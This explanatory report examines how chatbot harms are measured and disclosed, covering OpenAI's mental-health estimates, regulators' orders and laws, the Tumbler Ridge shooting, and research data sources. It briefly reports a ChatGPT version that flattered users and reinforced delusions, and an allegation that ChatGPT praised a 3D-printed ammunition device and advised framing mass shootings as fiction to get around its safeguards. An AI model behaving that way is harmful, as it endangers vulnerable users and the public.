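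OpenAI acknowledged the uncertainty in general terms. It called the percentages initial estimates that might change materially, and warned that later measurements might not be comparable. In a footnote, it compared the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### Why small errors matter so much

Suppose that 7 in 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier catches all of them but also wrongly flags 10 in 10,000 of the other users. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 700 and wrongly flag about 999. About 59% of its flags would be false, even though it correctly classifies 99.9% of unaffected users. An estimate based on the share of users flagged would be 0.17%, nearly two and a half times the true rate of 0.07%.

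OpenAI does not say whether its 0.07% is the raw share of flagged users or a figure that it corrected for such errors. If it is the raw share, the classifier must wrongly flag fewer than 7 in 10,000 unaffected users, because otherwise the false flags alone would exceed the published figure. The true share would then be

true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate),

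where the detection rate is the share of affected users that the system catches. With invented error rates, the same published 0.07% could mean any of the following numbers of people.

| Wrong flags per 10,000 unaffected users | Affected people, if the system catches every case | Affected people, if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 560,000 | 1,120,000 |
| 1 | 480,000 | 960,000 |
| 3 | 320,000 | 640,000 |
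| 5 | 160,000 | 320,000 |

Raising the number of false flags from one to five per 10,000 users cuts the estimate by two thirds. The largest number in the table is seven times the smallest. The two 0.15% estimates are somewhat less sensitive to false flags, because the same number of them makes up a smaller share of a larger total.

OpenAI could narrow one end of this range fairly easily by having clinicians read the conversations of 1,000 randomly chosen flagged users. If they confirmed 410 of the flags, the company would know that about 41% of its flags were correct, give or take three percentage points. Missed cases are much harder to count. If the system catches half the cases, a random sample of 100,000 unflagged users would contain about 35 people in crisis, and clinicians would have to read many private conversations to find them. A second model could do most of the reading, but it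 might miss the same people that the system missed.

### Whether ChatGPT causes the distress

A service with 800 million users would have many in crisis even if it had no effect on anyone's mental health. Platformer, citing the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American charity, reports that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That share is far higher than OpenAI's 0.15%, but it covers a whole year and includes people who told nobody, so the comparison doesn't show whether ChatGPT's users are better or worse off than other people.

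OpenAI counts very different cases alike. One user might already be suicidal, mention it to ChatGPT and call the helpline it recommends. Another might start with a mild suspicion about the neighbours and become convinced of a conspiracy after the chatbot has agreed with them for weeks. Families suing OpenAI allege harm of the second kind. Brown University School of Public Health (2025) mentioned seven lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven users to delusions and suicide, and a California court has since combined several such cases into one proceeding. OpenAI replied in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that the first filings often leave out much of the context and that people should reserve judgement.

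OpenAI's own records could help settle the question. In April 2025 the company released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and reinforced their delusions, and then withdrew it. OpenAI could check whether the share of users with signs of psychosis rose while that version was running and fell afterwards. It could also release an update to a random half of users first and compare the two halves over several weeks. It has published neither comparison. Neither would show what happened after people closed the app, unless OpenAI could link its records to medical ones. Police files would help little, because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy.

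### Adler's demand for proof

Two weeks before the estimates came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health problems and would soon allow erotic content for verified adults. Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI and left in late 2024, responded in an essay for The New York Times. He doubted that the problems were fixed and told the company to "Prove it", as Tangermann reported in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*. Adler called the new estimates a "great first step" but objected that OpenAI had given no rates for earlier months. In the essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*, he called for regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems.

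The evidence OpenAI had offered was about ChatGPT's answers rather than the number of people in distress. The company estimated that an update on October 3 had cut the rate of answers that fell short of its guidelines in real conversations by 65% to 80%, compared with the August 15 version. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so readers cannot tell whether poor answers fell from, for example, 20% to 7% of the total or from 2% to 0.7%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found a smaller improvement, of 39% to 52%.

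The largest improvement came in an automated test on conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, where the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that other AI models graded the answers, and that the company built the test around cases its existing models handled badly. Such a test favours the new model. If two models each failed in 10% of conversations, but not the same ones, then on a test made up entirely of the first model's failures, the first would score zero and the second might score around 90%, although neither is better overall. OpenAI had a good reason to choose hard cases, which was to find weaknesses, and it warned that the error rates do not represent average use.

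The August version that scored 27% belonged to the same GPT-5 release that OpenAI had praised for reducing poor responses in mental health emergencies. GPT-5 could be better than its predecessor and still fail most of the hardest cases, but a reader in August could not tell how common poor responses still were.

Outside researchers can test chatbots' answers independently. Psychiatrists at Columbia University have written prompts with clear signs of delusional thinking and analysed how chatbots respond, according to Columbia Magazine. But a researcher told Brown University School of Public Health that there are still few standard tests of chatbots' mental health advice. Outsiders also have to invent the conversations they test, while OpenAI can see how real ones develop over weeks.

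OpenAI has published further updates but no new estimates of how many users are in distress. Its February 2026 post announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, and put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the share of users with explicit signs of suicidal planning had stayed at 0.15%, their number would have grown from 1.2 million to 1.35 million.

In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another for a limited time. The company reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in its internal tests, but again gave no starting score. The rate could have risen from 40% to 60%, for example, or from 60% to 90%.

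Quarterly figures would supply the trend that Adler complained was missing, but they could change even if users' distress did not. If ChatGPT became better at responding to suicidal users, more of them might confide in it, and the share would rise. A change to the classifier could also raise or lower the figures. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to run each new classifier on a sample of older conversations as well, and publish both results.

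### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

Before OpenAI published its estimates, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had ordered seven companies to report on chatbots that act as companions. The orders, dated September 10, 2025, went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Anthropic.

The FTC asked how the companies measure, test and monitor harmful effects before and after release, especially on children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement, design and approve chatbot characters, enforce age limits and use personal information from conversations. Full answers would fill several gaps in OpenAI's disclosure, which has no breakdown by age and no error rates for the classifier. The question about money is especially relevant to emotional reliance, because a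 company that earns more when people keep chatting has a reason to tolerate users' attachment to its chatbot.

The companies had 45 days from receiving the orders to respond, according to PPC Land. A company that received its order on the first day had until October 25, two days before OpenAI published its estimates. The FTC may therefore have had much more detailed answers at about the time OpenAI gave the public three percentages. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings.

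The FTC issued these orders under a power to study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose, as Lennett (2025) explained in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. A separate investigation that began in summer 2026 could lead to a lawsuit. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that on October 14, 2026, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News. Investigators can compare marketing material with internal documents to check whether a company's own records contradict what it told customers. It is not public whether the demands cover the research behind OpenAI's mental health claims.

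On the same day, the attorneys general of eight states, among them Iowa, Arizona and Montana, sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Plaintiffs can obtain internal records through lawsuits, and some may become public at trial. But the records would concern the people and claims in dispute, so they could show what ChatGPT told a particular teenager without showing how often it gave similar answers.

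### California's annual reports

California will require regular figures under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor approved on October 13, 2025. The law applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, as well as some video game characters and voice assistants. The law does not name ChatGPT, but its definition seems broad enough to include it.

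From July 1, 2027, companies that offer such chatbots in California must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must say how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing the chatbot from engaging with users about them. The office must post the data on its website. No company has had to file yet, and the first reports should cover 2026. The law provides only yearly totals, unlike the laws that require companies to report individual incidents.

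These totals will be hard to interpret. They count referrals, not people, so a user who sees a helpline number ten times may add ten to the count. If ChatGPT made one referral a week to each of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate, it would make about 62 million referrals a year worldwide. The law does not specify whether companies should count only referrals to Californians. It also limits the reports to the listed items, which do not include the number of users or conversations, so the office cannot calculate a referral rate from the reports alone. A company could halve its total by making its system less sensitive, and would then offer help to fewer people.

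Companies must also use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable, according to the Daily Journal. Companies do not have to include the results in the report. An earlier draft required regular audits by independent third parties, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, and an industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed the bill at that stage. The final law does not require these audits. An auditor with access to a sample of conversations could have checked how many referrals went to people in crisis and how many people in crisis received no referral.

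## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the account OpenAI had banned

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had been describing gun violence to ChatGPT. Van Rootselaar was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police. The company banned the account but did not alert them.

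On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

The public learned of the ban ten days after the shooting, when the Journal published its story and OpenAI confirmed that it had flagged the account. The company had contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting, but perhaps not immediately. The Post Millennial's *OpenAI failed to disclose Canadian trans shooter's ChatGPT history*, citing The Globe and Mail, says that OpenAI staff met a provincial government representative the day after the shooting without mentioning the account, and asked for help reaching the RCMP the following day. The staff at the meeting may not have known about the account.

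OpenAI had received, kept, detected and investigated this case but had not published it. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) lists cases from OpenAI's February threat-intelligence report, and none of them concerns an individual who might attack someone.

### OpenAI's rule for calling the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews conversations. Classifiers and other automated tools flag a conversation, and trained staff review it in context, along with the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which OpenAI reserves for a small number of cases. OpenAI tells no one but the user about most bans for violence.

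NDTV reported that in June 2025 OpenAI's threshold for telling the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to the Canadian government that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in the account. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have applied "imminent" correctly, in which case the problem was the rule.

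British Columbia's government alleges in its lawsuit that the review team recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused. Weichel (2026) notes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that no court has tested this claim. If the claim is true, the employees who knew the conversations best wanted to report them, and the reporting threshold mattered less than who made the final decision.

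OpenAI has given two reasons for not reporting more users: the privacy of the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT, and the harm to those it reports wrongly. It told The Globe and Mail that officers arriving unannounced could cause a young person "distress", according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by a law firm that represents plaintiffs. This is a serious concern, especially for a teenager who is writing a violent story or is already in a mental health crisis. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to limit reports, because people may confide less in a chatbot that might report them.

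But banning a user without reporting them also has a drawback, because it removes them from the one place where someone had noticed the warning signs, and no one else follows up.

### What the company disclosed under pressure

On February 24 Canadian ministers met OpenAI's representatives. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said afterwards that he was disappointed to have heard no substantial new safety measures, Bloomberg reported in *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). The justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would make changes if the company did not.

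Two days later, OpenAI disclosed in O'Leary's letter to Solomon that Van Rootselaar had used a second ChatGPT account. The company has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after the police had named her. It then gave the account to investigators.

O'Leary also described a looser referral rule. Reviewers now consider that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that under this rule, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today. The company also promised to give the Canadian police a direct contact and to review the thresholds in its automated systems periodically.

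Outsiders cannot check the claim about the June account, and hindsight makes it easy to believe. The dates also raise a question. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which suggests that the work started before the shooting, while the banned account was already in the company's files. If OpenAI had applied the looser criteria to old bans before February, it would by its own account have reported Van Rootselaar. In March its chief executive, Sam Altman, assured Solomon that the company would take a second look at past cases, according to Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*

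In April, Altman apologised to the town in a letter to its local newspaper. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police to the account. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

### The lawsuits

The New York Times (2026) reported that victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September. British Columbia's government sued on September 21. All these cases are in California, where OpenAI is based. The plaintiffs argue that the company was negligent because it knew of the danger and did not tell the police, and the province says that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy."

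It is uncertain whether current law obliged OpenAI to make that call, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). The plaintiffs must also show that a call would have made a difference, which depends partly on what Canadian police and doctors already knew and did.

In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI argues that the cases belong in Canada because the police officers, mental health providers and school officials are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel them to testify (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report the account. Each is right about the location of the evidence they emphasize. The lawsuits were still before the California court in early December.

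The province asked OpenAI for the chat records before it sued, but the company refused. OpenAI then tried in court to keep them sealed. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that most of them be released on December 8, as The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported.

OpenAI had relied on British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing RCMP investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley answered that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. She called the company's reference to the privacy law vague. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. This finding may matter in other cases, since companies could otherwise cite the Act whenever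 someone asks for chat records. Other judges are free to disagree, however.

Conversations about making weapons and explosives will stay sealed while the parties work out a narrow proposal for handling them. The plaintiffs also wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. Corley refused, because a central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

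The magazine Mother Jones has published some of the conversations, citing unnamed sources. It reported that ChatGPT praised a device for ammunition that Van Rootselaar had made with a 3D printer, and advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. If the records confirm this, the case is about what ChatGPT told her as well as whether OpenAI should have called the police. A count of police referrals would not reveal what ChatGPT said, and it will have taken almost ten months, dozens of lawsuits and a court order for the public to find out.

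### The privacy commissioner's order

After the first news reports, the office of British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information on its policies and practices and on its applications' interactions with Van Rootselaar. According to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026), OpenAI did not comply, the office opened an investigation in June, and in September it ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI then asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order. The office announced this on October 27, according to OIPC's *Newsroom*, and has announced no outcome since.

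The commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT uses personal information in its answers and whether that use is appropriate, including the possibility that the answers influence people's behaviour. OpenAI did not immediately comment on its challenge, and La Presse Canadienne's account does not include the legal grounds for it.

OpenAI has thus told a Californian court that British Columbia is the better place to compel evidence, while resisting an order to produce evidence there. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because the first concerns Canadian witnesses and the second concerns OpenAI's own documents. The dispute shows that even a regulator with the power to issue orders can wait a long time for records about a single user. Even if the commissioner wins, the investigation may not explain why OpenAI decided against a referral, because it concerns the use of personal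 data.

### Would a duty to report have helped?

The police already knew Van Rootselaar. Officers had gone to her home several times over her mental health, and doctors had hospitalised her involuntarily more than once. The police had also taken guns from the household but returned them after the lawful owner, who was not Van Rootselaar, petitioned for them.

Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, concludes from this that a duty to report would do little good. Professionals assess threats by combining what people say with their history and access to weapons, but OpenAI had only the chat. Canadian law requires banks to report suspicious payments and doctors to report suspected child abuse, but Diab argues that predicting violence from conversations is much harder. A company that faces penalties for not reporting would report anything doubtful, and people would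 stop discussing dark thoughts with a chatbot.

False alarms can grow quickly. To use invented figures, suppose a company reviews 100,000 accounts flagged for violent content in a year, and 20 belong to people who will attack someone.

| Rule | Future attackers referred | Other people referred | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: clear signs of an imminent attack | 5 | 100 | 1 in 21 |
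| Looser: signs of risk without a stated plan | 12 | 2,000 | 1 in 168 |
| Legal duty with large fines | 18 | 20,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |

Moving from the strict rule to the looser one identifies seven more attackers but adds 1,900 false alarms, or about 270 for each additional attacker. Moving from the looser rule to the legal duty identifies six more, with 3,000 false alarms for each. If two officers spent three hours on a visit for every referral, the work would grow from about 600 officer-hours a year under the strict rule to about 120,000 under the legal duty. Police may still fail to prevent an attack after a referral.

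The police don't have to visit everyone the company refers, however. Suppose they first check their own records, and these show both a recent mental health crisis and guns in the home for half of the future attackers but only 1% of the others. Under the looser rule, this check would leave 6 future attackers and 20 other people, so nearly one in four would be a future attacker. Officers could visit all 26, but they would miss the other half of the attackers, and the company would still have given the police the private conversations of about 2,000 harmless people.

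Diab's argument is weak where it relies on OpenAI's lack of context, because that lack is a reason to pass a worrying case to someone who has the context. The police knew about the crises and the guns, and OpenAI knew about the violent conversations, but as far as is publicly known, nobody knew about both. Diab considers an independent body that would receive companies' reports and decide which to pass on, as Canada's financial intelligence agency does for banks. He objects that this body would also be working from fragments of conversation. That is true only if it has no access to other records, but giving it access would create a larger privacy problem.

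No one can know whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have saved anyone. It would have given them a new reason to look again at a household they had visited before, and might have counted against returning guns if they were still considering that. But the attack was still eight months away, and the police failed to prevent it even though they knew more about the shooter's life than OpenAI did.

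A law might also have changed nothing. According to 620 CKRM, Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thought a legal baseline for reporting would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), she called reporting every suspicion "just not workable". If Parliament had written "imminent and credible" into law in 2024, OpenAI could have made the same decision and cited the law to justify it. Eby's proposal of one national threshold would at least have taken the choice of wording away from the company, but the outcome would still depend on the wording and on who applied it.

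### The numbers a regulator would need

The police quickly need the name, location and relevant messages for a single case, and monthly totals are useless to them. A regulator can rarely act on a single urgent case, but it needs to know how many accounts the company's systems flagged for violence, how many its staff reviewed and banned, and how many it referred to the police. The number of cases in which managers overruled reviewers would be especially useful here.

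A regulator would also need the outcomes, which only the police have. For example, of 100 people referred, the police might find that 60 posed no danger, 25 were already known to them, and 15 needed urgent help. Without such figures, nobody can tell whether a threshold is too high or too low. The regulator would still need the number of flags, because a rise in referrals could simply reflect OpenAI's looser rule.

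OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for account data without the content of conversations, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, up from 224, 75 and 10 in the second half of 2025. These are requests that authorities made to OpenAI, not referrals that OpenAI made to them. The page also lists 126,597 reports of child exploitation for the first half of 2026. It has no figure for the users OpenAI reported to the police as potentially violent, although O'Leary had promised in the letter further work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement".

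### Canada's Bill C-34

An earlier Canadian bill, the Online Harms Act, died in Parliament in 2025. When it seemed likely to return after the shooting, Geist's *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026) opposed using it to make AI companies report private chats. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* took the other side, arguing that American companies had made safety decisions that no Canadian regulator had the power to examine.

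The government introduced its new bill, C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. It would create a Digital Safety Commission with authority over large social media services and AI chatbots. Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The bill does not require the chatbot's operator to call the police. The interruption could help someone who speaks openly, but a user who presents the plan as fiction might never trigger it.

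The bill does require information about referrals. Each operator must submit a digital safety plan that describes its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police of a risk of death or serious injury. The plan must also give the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances. Operators must publish the plan without the circumstances, and without anything else about the notifications that could harm a criminal investigation. Canadians would probably see the number of notifications, while the commission would also see the withheld details.

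Van Rootselaar's account would not have appeared in that total, because OpenAI flagged and reviewed it but decided not to notify the police. The bill does not explicitly require companies to report the number of such decisions, so a company that never called the police could report zero and comply. The bill allows the government to add items to the plan by regulation, which could give the commission more information. The simplest improvement would be to add the number of accounts that staff reviewed for threats of violence, the number they banned, and the number that reviewers wanted to refer to the police.

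Accredited researchers could ask the commission for access to the data behind the plans, but not to the content of chatbot conversations. Companies also could not tell researchers the circumstances in which they had notified the police. Researchers might therefore be able to check a company's totals, but not whether its decisions were sensible.

Some critics think the bill already goes too far. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear rules and large penalties could lead companies to send the police many false positives, giving officers private conversations that they would normally need a judge's permission to see. According to Fasken's *Government of Canada Introduces the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), penalties can reach 3% of a company's global revenue or 10 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater, with higher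 fines for some offences. But the provisions on police notification require a company to explain its criteria, not to refer anyone. Pressure to refer more users is more likely to come from concern about reputation, because a company that reports few referrals risks bad publicity after an attack.

By December 5 the parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Most of the debate has been about the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, not chatbots. The commission does not exist yet. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes an opposition member of Parliament who said that, by the government's own estimates, appointing the regulator and issuing its first rules or guidance would probably take 12 to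 18 months or more. Even if the bill passes early in 2027, Canada may not receive its first official count of police referrals before 2028.

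## Outside researchers' attempts to measure chatbot use

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, tested how chatbots answered questions about the September 2024 parliamentary elections in three German states, and described the test in *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*. The researchers wrote 817 prompts on subjects from voting dates to candidates' positions, and over two months they collected 598,717 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and two OpenAI models. They did not know whether real voters asked chatbots such questions.

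AlgorithmWatch asked Microsoft, Google and OpenAI how often certain terms related to the German state elections appeared in people's prompts. EU law did not yet give the researchers a working right to this information, so they had to rely on the companies' goodwill and the EU's election guidelines, according to *We Need Google Trends for AI* (Marsh, 2026), an essay by Oliver Marsh, who worked on the study. Microsoft eventually supplied monthly counts for a few keywords and some counts for the four days around each election. There were 2,000 to 4,000 matching prompts per state in August and more than 6,000 per state in September. Google expressed interest, but AlgorithmWatch describes Microsoft as the only company that worked with it. OpenAI did not respond to a request about the first test results, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections*.

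Even if the 6,000 prompts Microsoft counted in Thuringia came from 6,000 different voters, fewer than 0.4% of the roughly 1.7 million eligible voters there had asked Copilot about the election using the listed keywords. Copilot therefore seems unlikely to have swayed the result, unless most people used words that were not on the list. A question such as "Who should I vote for if I care about rents?" might not have matched any keyword.

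The number of prompts rose sharply around each election day, but the researchers could not tell whether people were deciding how to vote or looking up the results, because the four-day window covered both. In similar data that Microsoft supplied for the 2025 federal election, far more prompts mentioned the far-right AfD than any other party. Those prompts may have come from supporters, opponents or pupils doing homework. The researchers also had what they called "one shot" at choosing their keywords, and could not revise the request after seeing the first figures.

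Without data on use, even a very large test can mislead. When the researchers queried Gemini through its API, 45% of its answers were inaccurate before the first two elections and 60% before the third. But the Gemini app, which ordinary people use, blocked election questions very reliably, so few voters can have seen these mistakes. Conversely, a low error rate can still produce many wrong answers if a question is common. Suppose 200 people ask a chatbot a question it gets wrong half the time, and two million ask one it gets wrong 1% of the time. The first question leads to 100 wrong answers and the second to 20,000. Marsh makes this argument about chatbot tests in general. It applies to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) by ISD, a think tank, which gave six developers' chatbots 15 ordinary and five adversarial prompts about US elections for each state it studied. These simulated voter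 questions are a reasonable way to compare chatbots, but they cannot show how many voters received a wrong answer.

### A legal right to internal data

Researchers in Europe no longer depend entirely on companies' goodwill for data. Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets them request internal data from services that the European Commission has designated as "very large". To qualify, a service must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. About 25 services had this status by September 2026, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). They include social networks, online shops and pornography sites.

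AlgorithmWatch explains the procedure in a press release about its first request. A non-commercial research organisation applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, which checks among other things that the applicant can handle the data properly. The Irish regulator makes the final decision for companies with their European base in Ireland, such as OpenAI. The research must examine what the law calls systemic risks, such as those to public health, elections or freedom of speech, or whether the company's measures against these risks are adequate. A company can object, for instance because the data contain trade secrets, and the regulator can then mediate. The procedure opened in October 2025, too late for both German elections.

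ChatGPT was not on the list at that time. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. In early December, no researcher could yet force OpenAI to hand over data under Article 40(4). The closest test so far concerns Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results. AlgorithmWatch asked Google how many people still visit other websites after reading them. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported in September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was using its vetted-researcher access for this investigation, but gave no results. No request under Article 40(4) is publicly known to have produced data on chatbot prompts. Microsoft supplied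 its counts for the German elections voluntarily.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the label "search engine" covers. OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but ChatGPT answers many questions without searching the web. It will probably search if somebody asks when the polls close, but it may not if somebody describes their suicidal thoughts. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the designation does not appear to separate the two functions, and that the chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess anyway. The German media law scholar Tobias Mast also considers the classification defensible, but thinks that its consequences depend on how the authorities apply it (Mast, 2026, *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*). A narrow reading would let researchers study which newspapers ChatGPT cites but not the conversations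 behind OpenAI's mental health estimates, even though the law names users' mental well-being as one of its concerns.

Article 40(12), a separate provision, gives researchers access to a service's publicly visible data without vetting. This is valuable on social networks, where posts are public, though companies resist even there. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing such access. The provision will yield much less on ChatGPT because conversations are private. Researchers could perhaps collect the public catalogue of customised chatbots, including its ranking of popular ones, but not the questions people ask them.

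OpenAI has already published annual figures under the Act, but they cover its own moderation and were not designed to show what Europeans ask ChatGPT. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read the tables on users' complaints, official orders and the company's measures against illegal or forbidden content. Several measures against one item count separately, and warnings to users appear under the heading for suspensions, so a careless reader could overestimate how many people OpenAI suspended.

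How useful Article 40(4) becomes will depend on procedural details. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) found that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hindered research. When the Commission consulted on the procedure, AlgorithmWatch drew on its experience with Microsoft and asked for better checks on the accuracy of the data companies supply. It had also proposed letting researchers refine a request after a first look at the data. Being able to do so may matter more than the legal right itself, since researchers who have never seen a company's database can hardly know which tables to ask for.

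### Conversations that users agree to share

Researchers can also ask users directly for their conversations. The best-known collection, WildChat, began in 2023, when researchers from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities put a free chatbot running on OpenAI's models online. Visitors needed no account but had to agree to let the researchers record and publish their conversations. The first full version contained about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and the public collection has since grown to more than three million. Anyone can download it and check others' conclusions, which is not possible with a developer's logs.

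WildChat's users were unusual, however. They found the chatbot on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models, and many were probably more technical than the average ChatGPT user. Anonymity may also have attracted people who wanted to write things they would not type into a personal account. Automated filters flagged more than 10% of users' messages as toxic, which is probably far higher than the share on ChatGPT itself.

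Panels of known people have a different bias. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on 73,852 people in the United States who agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations, about 52 per person. A language model sorted each conversation into one of 28 subjects using only the user's messages. The researchers also have some information about the panel members, so they can compare groups. They found that mothers ask about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers do. But people planning a fraud are unlikely to join a university's research panel, and members may use another account for anything embarrassing. The Rutgers panel therefore probably understates illicit or embarrassing use, while WildChat probably overstates it. Nobody knows the size of either error, so averaging the two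 would not correct for them.

The panel is much more useful on ordinary subjects, and it answers some of the questions that Microsoft's keyword counts left open, at least for Americans. About 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law. In 53% of these, people asked about their own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, and 43% concerned society at large. Users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%, though they could have checked elsewhere without telling ChatGPT. If Germans behave similarly, they would rarely challenge ChatGPT when it gave a wrong answer about a candidate.

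Commercial panels are smaller and record fewer conversations per person. Rand Fishkin, who runs a market research company, analysed 41,961 conversations from 12,321 Americans, supplied by a firm that connects to people's ChatGPT accounts with their permission (Fishkin, 2026, *We Analyzed 118,000 ChatGPT Prompts from 12,000+ Users to Answer*). That is between three and four conversations per person in ten months. Allowing for the different periods, the Rutgers panel recorded roughly 13 times as many per person. Both panels are made up of Americans who agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations, so at least one must be a poor guide to how much an ordinary user chats.

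Where panels and developers measure something similar, their figures mostly point in the same direction but differ in size.

Coursework's share of Claude.ai use fell between November 2025 and February 2026, which Anthropic attributed partly to school holidays. Weekly figures from Rutgers, which cover different people and a different chatbot, support this explanation. They show questions about school falling by half over the winter break. The Rutgers panel also fits Google's finding that people often ask for medical advice outside office hours. Health reaches its highest share of the panel's conversations, about one in eight, at five and six in the morning.

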